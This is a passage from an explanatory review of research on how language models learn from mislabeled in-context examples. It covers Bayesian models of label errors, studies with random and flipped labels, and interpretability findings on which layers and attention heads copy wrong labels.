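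The reviewer with clumsy fingers also gets four labels wrong, but on unrelated messages. To treat those labels as deliberate, the model would need a rule with four separate exceptions. If each exception has prior odds of 999 to 1 against it, the odds still favor accidental errors over that rule by about 9.5 million to 1, even after the model sees the four labels.

The calculation also suggests when a learner will generalize an error into a wider rule. The four disputed-charge labels fit the rule "anything that mentions a charge is billing" as well as they fit the reviewer's narrower rule, so which rule the learner favors depends on its prior. One fault report that mentions a charge and carries the label "fault" would shift the odds 18-fold toward the narrower rule. A few correct examples of similar cases that the error doesn't affect can therefore limit how far the learner extends it, even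 if nobody has noticed the error.

This depends on which rules are available to the model. Given enough examples, a Bayesian learner settles on the available rule that makes those examples most probable. If the reviewer's actual rule isn't available, the model will settle on the nearest one, which may produce errors the reviewer never made.

### Fitting the switch to real models

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turn this reasoning into a formula that researchers can fit to a model's behavior. With $n$ demonstrations of one behavior in the prompt, the probability that the next example shows it too is

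$$p_n = \frac{\rho^+ (P^+)^{Kn+1} + \rho^- (P^-)^{Kn+1}}{\rho^+ (P^+)^{Kn} + \rho^- (P^-)^{Kn}}$$

Here $\rho^+$ is the prior probability of the task being demonstrated and $\rho^-$ that of the alternative. $P^+$ and $P^-$ are the probabilities of one such demonstration under each task. $K$ measures how efficiently the model learns from each example. For a run of wrong labels in the film example, $\rho^+$ is 0.001, $P^+$ is 0.9 and $P^-$ is 0.1. With $K = 1$ and four examples, the formula gives a 79 percent chance of another wrong label, matching the table. With $K = 0.5$, the switch comes at the seventh wrong label instead of the fourth.

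Arora and colleagues tested the formula on small models trained on synthetic documents like those of Xie and colleagues. When they fitted it to the first 5 percent of each learning curve and predicted the rest, its average error was 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the best of three other formulas. When they fitted all four formulas to the whole curve, the errors were almost identical, and a logistic curve did slightly better. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that a model computes anything like Bayes' rule.

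The fitted parameters are still useful because they separate the prior from the speed of learning. Comparing Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction training, Arora and colleagues conclude that the training made harmful behavior less probable at the start but did not make the model slower to learn it from examples. If the same is true of labels, training could raise the 999 in the film example without changing the factor of 9. A stronger prior would then delay the switch only briefly, because the odds shift exponentially with the number of wrong labels. A prior a thousand times stronger would take about three more wrong labels to overcome.

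Real models seem to learn less from each further example. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, write the log odds for the demonstrated behavior as

$$\log \frac{p(c \mid D)}{p(c' \mid D)} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $c$ is that behavior, $c'$ is the alternative, $b$ is the log prior odds, $N$ is the number of examples and $\gamma$ scales their effect. If $\alpha$ is zero, every example counts equally, as in the film calculation. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, ten examples count for only about three, and the switch in the film example comes at the tenth wrong label.

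They fitted the formula mainly to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using yes-or-no questions about a character's opinions and up to 128 examples. It predicted the model's probabilities on held-out data with a correlation of 0.98, including the sudden switch. They fitted it to averages over many prompts, which it describes better than individual prompts. In both this study and Arora and colleagues' study, all the examples in a prompt were consistent with one another, so it is still unclear how well either formula predicts the response to a mix of right and wrong labels.

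### Predicting a careless demonstrator

If a demonstrator gives the true label but slips 10 percent of the time, a model that assigns probability 1 to this description still gives the wrong label a probability of 10 percent. Like a clone, it therefore reproduces the slips when its outputs are sampled, but not under greedy decoding.

A more realistic learner also has to estimate how often the demonstrator slips. Dalal and Misra (2024), in *Beyond the Black Box*, describe label prediction with a beta prior, which acts like a stock of labels the model has already seen. If that stock contains $\alpha$ wrong labels and $\beta$ right ones, and the examples add $x$ wrong labels out of $n$, the predicted error rate is

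$$\frac{\alpha + x}{\alpha + \beta + n}$$

Suppose the stock is equivalent to ten labels, one of them wrong. These invented numbers illustrate what changes between a short prompt and a large training set.

| Examples | Predicted error rate if 20% are wrong | Predicted error rate if all are right | Rise due to the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17% | 3% | 13 points |
| 2,000 | 20% | 0.05% | 20 points |

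With twenty examples, the prior pulls the estimate below the reviewer's actual error rate. With 2,000, the prior hardly matters and the learner reproduces that rate almost exactly, as a well-trained clone does. On this account, prompting and cloning both predict what the demonstrator would do, whether or not it is correct, but they differ in how strong the prior is and how much data there is to overcome it. The comparison is loose because a fine-tuned model also starts from pre-training, and *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* warns against treating gradient training as Bayesian updating of a network's weights.

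Coin flips are a simple test of whether real models estimate rates like this. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) reports that models start from poor priors about a biased coin but then update in a roughly Bayesian way. *BayesBench* (2026) found more mixed results. After models saw 100 flips of a coin that landed heads 25, 50 or 75 percent of the time, their predictions had usually moved in the right direction, but smaller models often stayed too close to 50 percent and larger ones often moved too far toward 0 or 100. If models treat label errors like coin flips, sampling from a small model would produce more errors than a mostly careful demonstrator makes, and sampling from a large one would produce fewer.

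### Are real models Bayesian?

In the film example, only the numbers of right and wrong labels matter, and their order doesn't. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of this called the martingale property. For observations $z_1, \dots, z_n$ and any $k$, it requires

$$p(z_{n+1} = z \mid z_1, \dots, z_n) = p(z_{n+k} = z \mid z_1, \dots, z_n)$$

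Suppose a model is given fifty of a reviewer's labels and estimates a 20 percent chance that the next one is wrong. We then have it generate more labeled examples and add them to the prompt. These examples contain no new information about the reviewer, so the model's estimated chance of error for a later label, averaged over many such continuations, should still be 20 percent. If the average drifts, the model has changed its estimate without evidence.

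Falck and colleagues ran the test on Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models up to GPT-4. Given fifty random zeros and ones, most models passed when they generated 25 more values, although GPT-4 failed for some error rates. Failures were more common when the models generated 100 values. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main comparison, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on invented patient records. In a related test, uncertainty shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 as data accumulated. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

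The result rules out exact Bayesian inference of the kind in the film example, at least for those models on small synthetic datasets, but it doesn't rule out every Bayesian account. The martingale test assumes that the order of the examples carries no information. In the theory of Xie and colleagues, the model learns from whole documents, where order matters because an author may tire, change the subject or start quoting someone else. A model that took this into account could fail the test and still make good inferences about documents.

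However, that defense is of little help to someone with a single prompt. If position matters, we can't predict exactly when the model will switch by counting right and wrong labels. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) reports in its review of earlier work that models do weight evidence by its position. It also cites *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025), which finds Bayesian behavior only on average over different orderings of the context. A developer who sees a model ignore a wrong label in one place can't assume it would ignore the same label elsewhere in the prompt.

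Evidence from models' internal activity favors an approximate version of the theory. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, prompted six open models with sequences from 40 hidden Markov models. At each point in a sequence, Bayes' rule gives the correct probabilities for the generator's hidden state. A linear readout of the models' internal activity recovered these probabilities well, explaining 83 to 99 percent of their variation at the best layer. When the researchers replaced or shifted that part of the activity in line with the probabilities, prediction quality stayed close to normal, while control changes damaged it badly, which suggests that the models use this information. The sequences were artificial, so the study doesn't establish whether models track a human labeler's reliability in the same way.

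Filbry and colleagues ran a more explicit test, asking models to state their probabilities. In one task, models had to identify an invented protein from a series of measurements. The prompt gave the prior probability of each protein and the exact statistics of each measurement. Without written reasoning, five open models strayed far from the correct probabilities after a few measurements. By the end, they gave the right protein at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal Bayesian did. Three of the models could also reason before answering, and when they did, they came close to the correct probabilities on the simpler version of the task. Their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic.

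A reasoning model can therefore probably do the calculation in the film example if given the numbers. But a prompt with twenty labeled messages doesn't include how often the reviewer slips or which mistaken rules are plausible. The model would first have to consider that the labels might be wrong, and the protein task doesn't test whether it does.

### A learning algorithm inside the model

Another line of research describes in-context learning as an algorithm that the network runs in its forward pass, the computation that turns a prompt into a prediction. The forward pass fits a temporary classifier to the examples, much as a training step would, but without changing the weights.

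Frei and Vardi (2024), in *Trained Transformer Classifiers Generalize and Exhibit Benign Overfitting In-Context*, analyze a very simple transformer for which they can write this classifier down. Each example is a list of numbers $x_i$ with a label $y_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$. One class centers on a point $\mu$ and the other on $-\mu$, and $\mu$ differs from task to task. After $M$ examples, the network labels a new input $x$ by the sign of

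$$\hat y = \Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i x_i\Big)^{\!\top} W x$$

where $W$ is a matrix learned in pre-training. This matches the prediction of a linear classifier after one step of gradient descent, adjusted by $W$. The sum works like a vote. Correctly labeled examples push it toward $\mu$ and wrongly labeled ones push it away, so if a share $p$ of the labels is flipped, the average keeps $1-2p$ of its strength in the right direction. With 20 percent flipped, 60 percent of the signal remains, and with 40 percent flipped, 20 percent remains. Frei and Vardi prove that for any flip rate below one half, the network labels almost all new inputs correctly if it has enough examples and the classes are far enough apart. It can do this even if its pre-training contained no flipped labels.

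The same network can repeat every wrong label when the query is one of the examples in the prompt. Suppose each input has 10,000 features with standard noise, $\mu$ is 20 units from the origin, $W$ has no effect, and four of twenty labels are flipped. When the query is a mislabeled example, its own term in the sum contributes about 10,400 in favor of the wrong label. The other nineteen terms contribute about 5,200 in favor of the right one, so the network repeats the mistake. A new input has no term of its own in the sum. The twenty examples contribute about 4,800 in favor of its correct label, and random noise of around 500 is too small to change the answer.

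Statisticians call this benign overfitting, because the learner fits the errors in its data without carrying them over to new cases. It requires many more features than examples, and classes that are moderately far apart. If the classes are too close, the network memorizes the labels but can't classify new inputs. If they are very far apart, the vote corrects the mislabeled examples too. Frei and Vardi illustrate the idea with a model that is given a list of countries and capitals, repeats the wrong capitals on it, but answers correctly for other countries. They did not test this on a language model.

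When measuring error transmission, it matters whether the test input already appeared in the examples. If a test shows a mislabeled example and then repeats the same question, as Chua and colleagues' test did, a network could give the wrong answer every time yet never make that mistake on a new input.

Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng (2026), in *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers*, trained the same kind of classifier and flipped up to 40 percent of the labels in its context. With 500 features, twenty examples and 20 percent of labels flipped, the classifier reproduced the context labels and also classified new inputs correctly. This result did not hold when the classes were less separated. In a run with 1,500 features and poorly separated classes, the classifier reproduced 75 percent of the context labels and did no better than chance on new inputs.

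They also gave such tasks to commercial models, including GPT-4o mini, by typing the numbers into the prompt. These models often classified new inputs better than they recovered labels from the context. But the researchers hid each label before asking for it, so both tests measured prediction. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether these models memorize labels or repeat wrong ones they can see.

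Larger trained networks also tolerate some noise. In *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained twelve-layer transformers to predict numerical values from examples. The models performed well with several kinds of moderate random noise added to every value, but poorly with noise that multiplied each value by a random factor or added one of two fixed amounts to some of them. Models trained on noisy values did better when the prompt was very noisy. A Bayesian would expect this, since a learner that has encountered unreliable demonstrators should give each example less weight.

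The two accounts are compatible. In Frei and Vardi's task, with clean labels and equal noise in all directions, the label-weighted sum also gives the most probable answer under Bayes' rule. In Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026), *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, a small transformer trained on many numerical tasks closely matched the predictions of an explicit Bayesian model. The researchers could also adjust the transformer's prior by placing data from related tasks earlier in the context, which changed its predictions for the new task accordingly. They varied which tasks were likely but kept the noise fixed, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn how reliable a demonstrator is from the demonstrator's earlier work.

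Unlike a language model, these small networks have no prior knowledge of what the labels mean. In Frei and Vardi's pre-training, every direction of $\mu$ was equally likely, so $+1$ and $-1$ were interchangeable. If a demonstrator flips every label, the network follows the flipped labels from the first example. A language model has been trained on many reviews in which "positive" means positive. If it behaves like the learner in the film example, it will keep predicting the usual labels after the first few flipped examples, then switch to the flipped ones.

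## Random and flipped labels in the prompt

Random labels contain no information about which answer goes with which input, while flipped labels contain as much information as correct ones but point to the opposite answers. A model that relies on its prior should do well with either. A model that learns from the labels should make uncertain predictions after random labels and consistently wrong ones after flipped labels. Researchers began testing this systematically in 2022, and the first results suggested that labels hardly matter.

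### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave six language models of 774 million to 175 billion parameters prompts with 16 examples each. The tasks came from 26 datasets and included sentiment analysis, hate speech detection and multiple-choice questions. Replacing every label with one drawn at random from the task's possible answers lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, and these prompts still worked much better than prompts with no examples.

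Other changes hurt performance more. Replacing the inputs with sentences from unrelated text lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most setups. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. Min and colleagues concluded that examples mainly show a model what the inputs look like, which answers are possible and how to format them. The model already has the link between input and answer from pre-training.

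However, random labels are a weak test of whether models copy errors. In a task with two labels, about half the random ones are correct by chance, so the examples don't favor the flipped rule over the true one. The Bayesian learner in the film example would also keep its prior after such a prompt. When Min and colleagues made every label wrong, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10 points on classification tasks. MetaICL, a smaller model fine-tuned for in-context learning, kept 92 percent of the benefit of examples.

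Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, argued that averaging over many tasks had hidden large effects. They varied the share of correct labels on 17 classification datasets and fitted a straight line to the resulting accuracies. On average, accuracy fell by about 0.31 points for each percentage point of wrong labels. At that rate, four wrong labels out of twenty would lower accuracy by about 6 points, and random labels in a two-label task would lower it by about 15.

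The accuracy loss ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815 points on a hate speech dataset. On that dataset, GPT-J's accuracy was up to 80 points lower with all labels wrong than with all labels correct. In most of the tasks where wrong labels barely lowered accuracy, the model did little better than guessing even with correct labels, so it had little accuracy to lose.

The hate speech figure probably overstates how much the model learned from individual labels. The dataset is unbalanced, so flipping every label also changes which label is most common in the prompt. A model that favors the common label would lose a lot of accuracy without learning a reversed rule. When Yoo and colleagues balanced the examples for several unbalanced datasets, wrong labels reduced accuracy less, but it still fell by 0.19 points for one model and 0.31 for another with each percentage point of wrong labels.

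The two studies also set up the task differently. Many of Min and colleagues' results come from the "channel" method, which picks the label that makes the input most probable. Yoo and colleagues found that this method makes models less sensitive to wrong labels than predicting the label directly. A more detailed task description in the prompt also reduced this sensitivity, while adding examples, up to 16, increased it.

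### Flipped labels and accuracy below chance

In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues made the errors consistent. They used six datasets with two labels each, put 32 examples in the prompt and flipped a growing share of their labels, up to all of them, but still scored the answers against the true labels.

Suppose a model classifies 90 percent of film reviews correctly when the examples in its prompt have correct labels, and the test contains equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. If the example labels are flipped, its accuracy depends on how it responds to them.

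| What the model does after flipped examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Relies on its prior | 90% |
| Guesses | 50% |
| Always gives the same label | 50% |
| Follows each rule half the time | 50% |
| Follows the flipped rule | 10% |

Accuracy far below 50 percent is evidence that the model has adopted the flipped rule, because a model can't be wrong that reliably unless it can tell positive reviews from negative ones. Accuracy of 50 percent could mean that the model adopted the rule on half the reviews, but it could also mean that the model only learned to rely less on its prior. Error transmission is 0.40 in all three rows with 50 percent accuracy. The flawed examples harmed performance in all three, but the model used the flipped rule in only one.

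The largest models of the time did fall well below chance. Accuracy for text-davinci-002, from OpenAI's InstructGPT family, fell from 90.3 percent with correct labels to 22.5 percent with all labels flipped, an error transmission of 0.68. If it had followed the flipped labels completely, its accuracy would have been 9.7 percent. Small models barely changed their answers, and most stayed at or above chance even with every label flipped.

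Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override a prior emerges with scale. But the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, fell only to about chance, and they grouped it with the small models for that reason, which makes the claim partly circular. The cleanest comparison is within Google's PaLM family, whose models differ only in size (8, 62 and 540 billion parameters). The lowest accuracy any of them reached with fully flipped labels was 31 percent.

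Instruction tuning, which fine-tunes a model on many tasks phrased as instructions, weakened the effect. Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, did not fall below chance at any size. When the labels were "foo" and "bar" instead of "negative" and "positive", the smallest Flan-PaLM beat the smallest PaLM by 9.6 points, so it was not simply worse at learning from examples. Instruction tuning improved the model's use of the examples but strengthened its reliance on the meaning of the label words even more. The result may not hold for every kind of post-training, since text-davinci-002 had also learned to follow instructions and flipped its answers more than any PaLM model.

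Wei, Hou and colleagues showed in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2023) that further training can restore a model's ability to follow flipped labels. They fine-tuned Flan-PaLM on prompts from 22 datasets after removing the instructions and replacing the labels with arbitrary words, numbers or strings of letters. The model could solve each task only by working out from the examples what the new labels meant. None of the training prompts contained flipped labels.

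They tested the resulting models on new tasks with four examples per label, scoring answers against the flipped labels, so a higher score means the model followed those labels more often. Scores rose by 26.5 points for the 8-billion-parameter model, 33.7 for the 62-billion and 34.0 for the 540-billion. Because the instruction-tuned models had started far below chance, these gains brought the average only to about chance, though on some datasets the models clearly followed the flipped rule. The smallest model also lost 6 to 7 points on ordinary tasks with natural labels. Training that makes a model better at learning an unusual rule from examples can thus also make it more likely to adopt a reviewer's mistakes.

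### Learning the new rule without losing the old one

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured models' answers and the probabilities the models gave to each label. They tested Llama and Falcon models, most with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on nine tasks, using from zero examples to as many as fit in the prompt.

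When a model could do a task, random labels almost always lowered the probability it gave to the correct answers. For Llama-2-70B on film reviews, the average log probability of the correct label fell by 0.51. For comparison, a drop in probability from 1 to 0.5 lowers the log probability by 0.69. A shift like this can easily leave unchanged which label the model ranks highest. Kossen and colleagues give this as one reason Min and colleagues found that random labels had so little effect. They also point out that Min and colleagues mostly used smaller models and never used more than 16 examples in the main tests.

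A further experiment ruled out the strongest version of the view that examples only identify a task the model already knows. Kossen and colleagues asked models to identify the writer of each message in a private exchange between two of the researchers. The models couldn't have learned the two writing styles in pre-training, yet all except one did better than guessing, and accuracy rose with the number of examples.

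The models learned to give the flipped answers well above chance, so Kossen and colleagues dispute the claim that small models don't change their predictions. But the models remained less certain of flipped answers than of ordinary ones, and the gap stopped shrinking as more examples were added. On film reviews, the difference in entropy was 0.52 for Llama-2-7B and 0.17 for Llama-2-70B. The maximum entropy for a two-label prediction is 0.69. Stating in the prompt that the labels were flipped helped at first but made no difference with many examples.

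Greedy decoding removes this remaining uncertainty from the output, so a model that has mostly learned a consistent error reproduces it more often, as a clone does.

Kossen and colleagues conclude that examples in a prompt can't fully overcome what a model learned in pre-training. This conclusion goes somewhat beyond their data, because the prompts could hold only a limited number of examples. If each new example has less effect than the last, as in Bigelow and colleagues' formula, a learning curve can look flat well before it stops rising.

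*Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, 2024) used the longer prompts that newer models accept to supply hundreds of examples. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) cites this work as evidence that many examples can overcome biases from pre-training. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) cites it as finding that smaller models struggle to override label meanings even with hundreds of examples. If both descriptions are right, more examples alone can overcome the plateau in some models but not in all.

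*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) tested a task in which the model reads a series of steps and decides whether they lead back to the starting point. When the experimenters swapped the labels "yes" and "no", prompting alone did very badly.

### Do small models flip?

Two studies from late 2025 seem to disagree about small models, mostly because they scored answers differently. In October, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) reported in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* that models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters can all learn flipped tasks. In November, Krishna Kumar reported that models of 1 to 12 billion parameters never override the meaning of a label.

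Krishna Kumar tested eight models on eight tasks with one to eight examples. The main measure, the "semantic override rate", is the share of answers that match both the true label and the flipped label. These labels always differ, so even a model that followed the flipped examples perfectly would score zero. The reported rate of zero is therefore no evidence about what these models can learn.

Accuracy figures in the same paper show that on SST-2, a set of film reviews, several models follow the flipped rule more often as the number of flipped examples grows.

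| Accuracy on film reviews (%) | 8 correct examples | 1 flipped | 2 flipped | 4 flipped | 8 flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 91.9 | 78.5 | 83.4 | 66.4 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 92.5 | 86.6 | 76.4 | 68.6 | 47.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0 | 92.3 | 78.3 | 64.7 | 52.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B, instruction-tuned | 93.1 | 90.1 | 85.0 | 73.0 | 63.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B, instruction-tuned | 90.7 | 87.0 | 87.9 | 84.8 | 81.6 |

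After eight flipped examples, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B scored well below chance. It had partly adopted the flipped rule, and its accuracy was still falling steeply at the eighth example. Gemma-3-4B's accuracy hardly changed. The other three models finished between 47 and 63 percent, which could mean confusion or partial adoption of the flipped rule.

A task with four labels makes it easier to tell copied errors from general confusion. For news articles, Krishna Kumar shifted every label one place along, so that world news became "sports", sports became "business", and so on. After eight such examples, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B was 43.9 percent accurate, compared with 85.6 percent after correct examples. It gave the shifted label in 20.8 percent of cases and the other two wrong labels in the remaining 35.3 percent, or about 18 percent each. The demonstrated error was hardly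 more common than either of the others, so most of the lost accuracy here came from confusion. About two examples per topic may be too few to reveal the pattern.

Wang and colleagues gave models 4 to 32 examples with flipped labels on 16 datasets, including ones for hate speech and sentiment. They compared transformers with state-space models, which update a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token, and with hybrids of the two. They scored answers against the flipped labels and reported the gain over a prompt with no examples. Every model gained, and transformers and other models with attention gained most as examples were added.

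However, a higher score than with no examples doesn't establish that a model has adopted the flipped rule. Suppose a model gets 70 percent of answers right without examples, which is 30 percent when scored against flipped labels. If flipped examples reduce it to guessing, its score rises 20 points to 50 percent, even though it hasn't learned the flipped rule. The study therefore shows that flipped examples move even very small models away from their priors, but the gains alone can't show how many of those models learn the flipped rule.

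So the two studies don't contradict each other. Both used ordinary label words, but Wang and colleagues gave the models up to four times as many examples. Krishna Kumar's prompts also began with an instruction to classify each review as positive or negative, which conflicts with flipped examples. This instruction probably made the models less likely to adopt the flipped labels, since Yoo and colleagues found that detailed task descriptions reduce the effect of wrong labels.

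### What decides whether a model adopts an error

The meaning of the label words can influence a model about as strongly as the examples do. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, measured the two effects separately in three base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained twelve examples of a simple distinction, such as sentences about animals versus food. The researchers labeled the sentences "animal" and "food" correctly in one version and swapped the labels in another.

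They measured the margin, the log probability of the label the examples call for minus that of the other label. Let $R$ be the part of the margin that follows the examples and $P$ the part that follows the meaning of the words. Then

$$\text{margin}_{\text{ordinary}} = R + P, \qquad \text{margin}_{\text{swapped}} = R - P$$

so half the sum of the two margins gives $R$ and half their difference gives $P$. Across the three models, $R$ was about 2.7 to 2.9 and $P$ about 2.2 to 2.7. With $R = 2.8$ and $P = 2.5$, the label the examples call for leads by 200 to 1 when the labels are ordinary, but by only 1.35 to 1, or 57 percent to 43, when they are swapped. Near-chance accuracy can therefore result from two strong influences that almost cancel out. In that case, a slight change to the prompt could change many answers.

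A label without a relevant meaning doesn't meet this resistance. Kossen and colleagues found that models learned the labels "A" and "B" equally fast whichever class each one stood for, more slowly than ordinary labels but faster than flipped ones. If the company in the customer-message example used codes such as "C7" instead of "cancellation", the model could more easily learn both the company's own rules and a reviewer's mistakes.

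A model's accuracy without examples doesn't always show how strong its prior is. When asked whether two questions mean the same thing, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B in Krishna Kumar's study scored 40.6 percent with no examples, 78.4 percent after correctly labeled examples and 71.6 percent after examples with every label flipped. The flipped examples improved accuracy by 31 points, only about 7 points less than the correct ones did. The model evidently had some relevant knowledge that it didn't apply until it had seen the format.

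More examples make a model more likely to adopt the demonstrator's errors only if those errors are consistent enough. In Wang and colleagues' tests, adding examples lowered performance when none or a quarter of the labels were correct, but helped most of the models when three quarters were correct. Slips and consistent errors should produce this pattern, since more labels strengthen whichever answer has the majority.

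The order of the examples also matters. Kossen and colleagues gave models equal numbers of correct and flipped examples, either in two blocks or alternating. The models' predictions tended to follow whichever labeling rule came last. In the customer-message example, four mislabeled messages could therefore do more harm at the end of the prompt than at the beginning.

Liu found a more extreme effect in six base models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. When all eight examples in the prompt had the label "cat", the models labeled at most 12 percent of dog descriptions correctly, compared with 51 to 86 percent when the prompt contained equal numbers of both labels. Adding one correctly labeled dog at the end of a prompt raised accuracy from 0 to 100 percent, while adding the same example at the beginning had no effect. The models had stopped using a label that was missing from the examples, rather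 than learning to swap dogs and cats. Liu tested only the animal whose label was missing, and a model that always answers "cat" would score 50 percent on a balanced test.

A consistent error can remove a label from the prompt in this way. If a prompt contains four cancellations and the reviewer filed all of them under billing, "cancellation" never appears as an answer. In a version of the task with four animals, Liu found that leaving "dog" out of the labels cut the probability of that answer by a factor of 1.6 to 9.4. The model may then fail on every cancellation, including the many that have nothing to do with a disputed charge. The effect may be weaker in chat models, though. In one instruction-tuned Llama model, using the normal chat format reduced the loss of accuracy to 18 points.

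Among small models, size alone is a poor predictor of how far flipped examples shift a model's answers. In the film-review results, Llama-3.1-8B moved much further toward the flipped rule than the larger Gemma-3-12B did. After eight flipped examples, the 1-billion-parameter Gemma was 66.9 percent accurate and the 4-billion-parameter one 81.6 percent, though the smaller model was also less accurate after correct examples.

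The effect of post-training also varies by task. Flipped examples reduced accuracy more for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B than for the instruction-tuned version on five of Krishna Kumar's eight tasks. The difference was largest for hate speech, where the base version lost about 41 points and the instruction-tuned version lost 13. On the other three, the instruction-tuned version lost more.

The 2025 and 2026 experiments described here used models with at most 12 billion parameters, and none tested a current frontier model. The clearest evidence that very large models adopt flipped labels still comes from text-davinci-002 and PaLM. Larger models may now need fewer consistent errors before they start to follow them, but newer post-training could also have made their priors harder to override. The published results don't show which effect is stronger.

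## How wrong examples are processed inside the model

Wrong examples could prevent a model from ever working out the correct answer, or the model could work it out partway through and then replace it with a wrong one. Accuracy is the same in both cases, so researchers have looked at the model's internal computation.

### Looking inside a transformer

A transformer processes text in a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. It keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to the values in that list. After the last layer, the list at the final token determines the probability of each possible next token.

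Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention head gives every earlier token a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and copies in a mix of their information in those proportions. The MLP transforms only what is already stored at a single token, so anything the model takes from the examples in its prompt has to arrive through attention.

Some attention heads, called induction heads, continue repeated patterns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this kind of research, illustrates them with the sequence A B C A B. At the second B, an induction head attends to C, the token that followed the first B, and makes C more likely to come next. It relies on an earlier head, which has marked C as following a B. Two film reviews rarely share their exact words, so a head that does the same with labeled examples has to match the kind of input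 rather than the exact token.

Researchers mostly use three tools to study what happens inside the model. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a property from the residual stream, such as whether the examples involve addition. If it succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it. Early decoding, or the logit lens, applies the model's final output step to an intermediate layer, which gives the answer the model would produce if it stopped there. Ablation sets a component's output to zero or to its average and measures how the model's behavior changes.

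### The layer where answers diverge

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, compared prompts with correct and incorrect labels on 14 text classification datasets, with up to 40 examples per prompt. In each incorrect prompt they swapped the labels so that every category always had the same wrong one. On the datasets with more than two labels, GPT-J became about twice as likely to choose the demonstrated wrong label as the number of examples rose to 40. At least part of the drop in accuracy therefore came from copying the wrong labels rather than confusion.

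Halawi and colleagues used early decoding, which reads predictions from a model's intermediate layers, to find where GPT-J began copying wrong examples. Through the first 13 of its 28 layers, accuracy was about the same whether the examples were right or wrong. On all but two datasets, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14, which the researchers call the critical layer. After that, accuracy rose with correct examples and fell with incorrect ones. The researchers then disabled parts of the model after layer 16.

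| GPT-J, average accuracy (%) | Correct examples | Incorrect examples | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete model | 65.5 | 37.4 | 28.1 |
| No late MLPs | 65.8 | 38.0 | 27.9 |
| No late attention heads | 64.5 | 47.6 | 16.9 |
| Neither | 64.0 | 47.7 | 16.3 |

Removing the late attention heads helped almost as much as removing the late layers, while removing the late MLPs had almost no effect. So much of the error in GPT-J's answer comes through late attention. But a gap of 16 points remains even without the late layers, so the wrong examples already do some of their harm in earlier layers.

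The effect is also clearest in GPT-J. In GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, removing the late layers raised accuracy after incorrect examples only from 45.2 to 46.1 percent, and removing just the late attention heads lowered it slightly. The prompt's wording also mattered, as accuracy on film reviews rose and then fell across GPT-J's layers for ten of fifteen prompt formats.

The model's early answer seems to come from the ordinary meaning of the label words, which is part of its prior. When Halawi and colleagues replaced the labels "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B", early decoding no longer beat chance after incorrect examples. This result weakens the case that the model recognizes the truth and then imitates a falsehood. If the early answer does come from the prior, stopping the model early would discard a company's deliberate house rule along with a reviewer's mistake.

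### Heads that copy labels

Halawi and colleagues then looked for the particular heads responsible. They wanted heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples, and specifically to labels that follow inputs of the same class as the new one. For a head $h$ and a new input $x$, they used the score

$$\mathrm{PM}^h = \sum_{i:\,\text{same class}} \mathrm{Att}^h(x, y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{L-1} \sum_{i:\,\text{other class}} \mathrm{Att}^h(x, y_i)$$

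where $\mathrm{Att}^h(x, y_i)$ is the attention from the new input to the label of example $i$, and $L$ is the number of possible labels. They computed it on a toy task of sorting words into plants, sports and animals, and set the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J to zero. Across the 14 datasets, this reduced the gap between correct and incorrect prompts by an average of 38.9 percent and cost 1.3 points of accuracy after correct examples. Removing five random heads barely helped. The reduction was smaller, about 15 percent, when only half of the labels were wrong.

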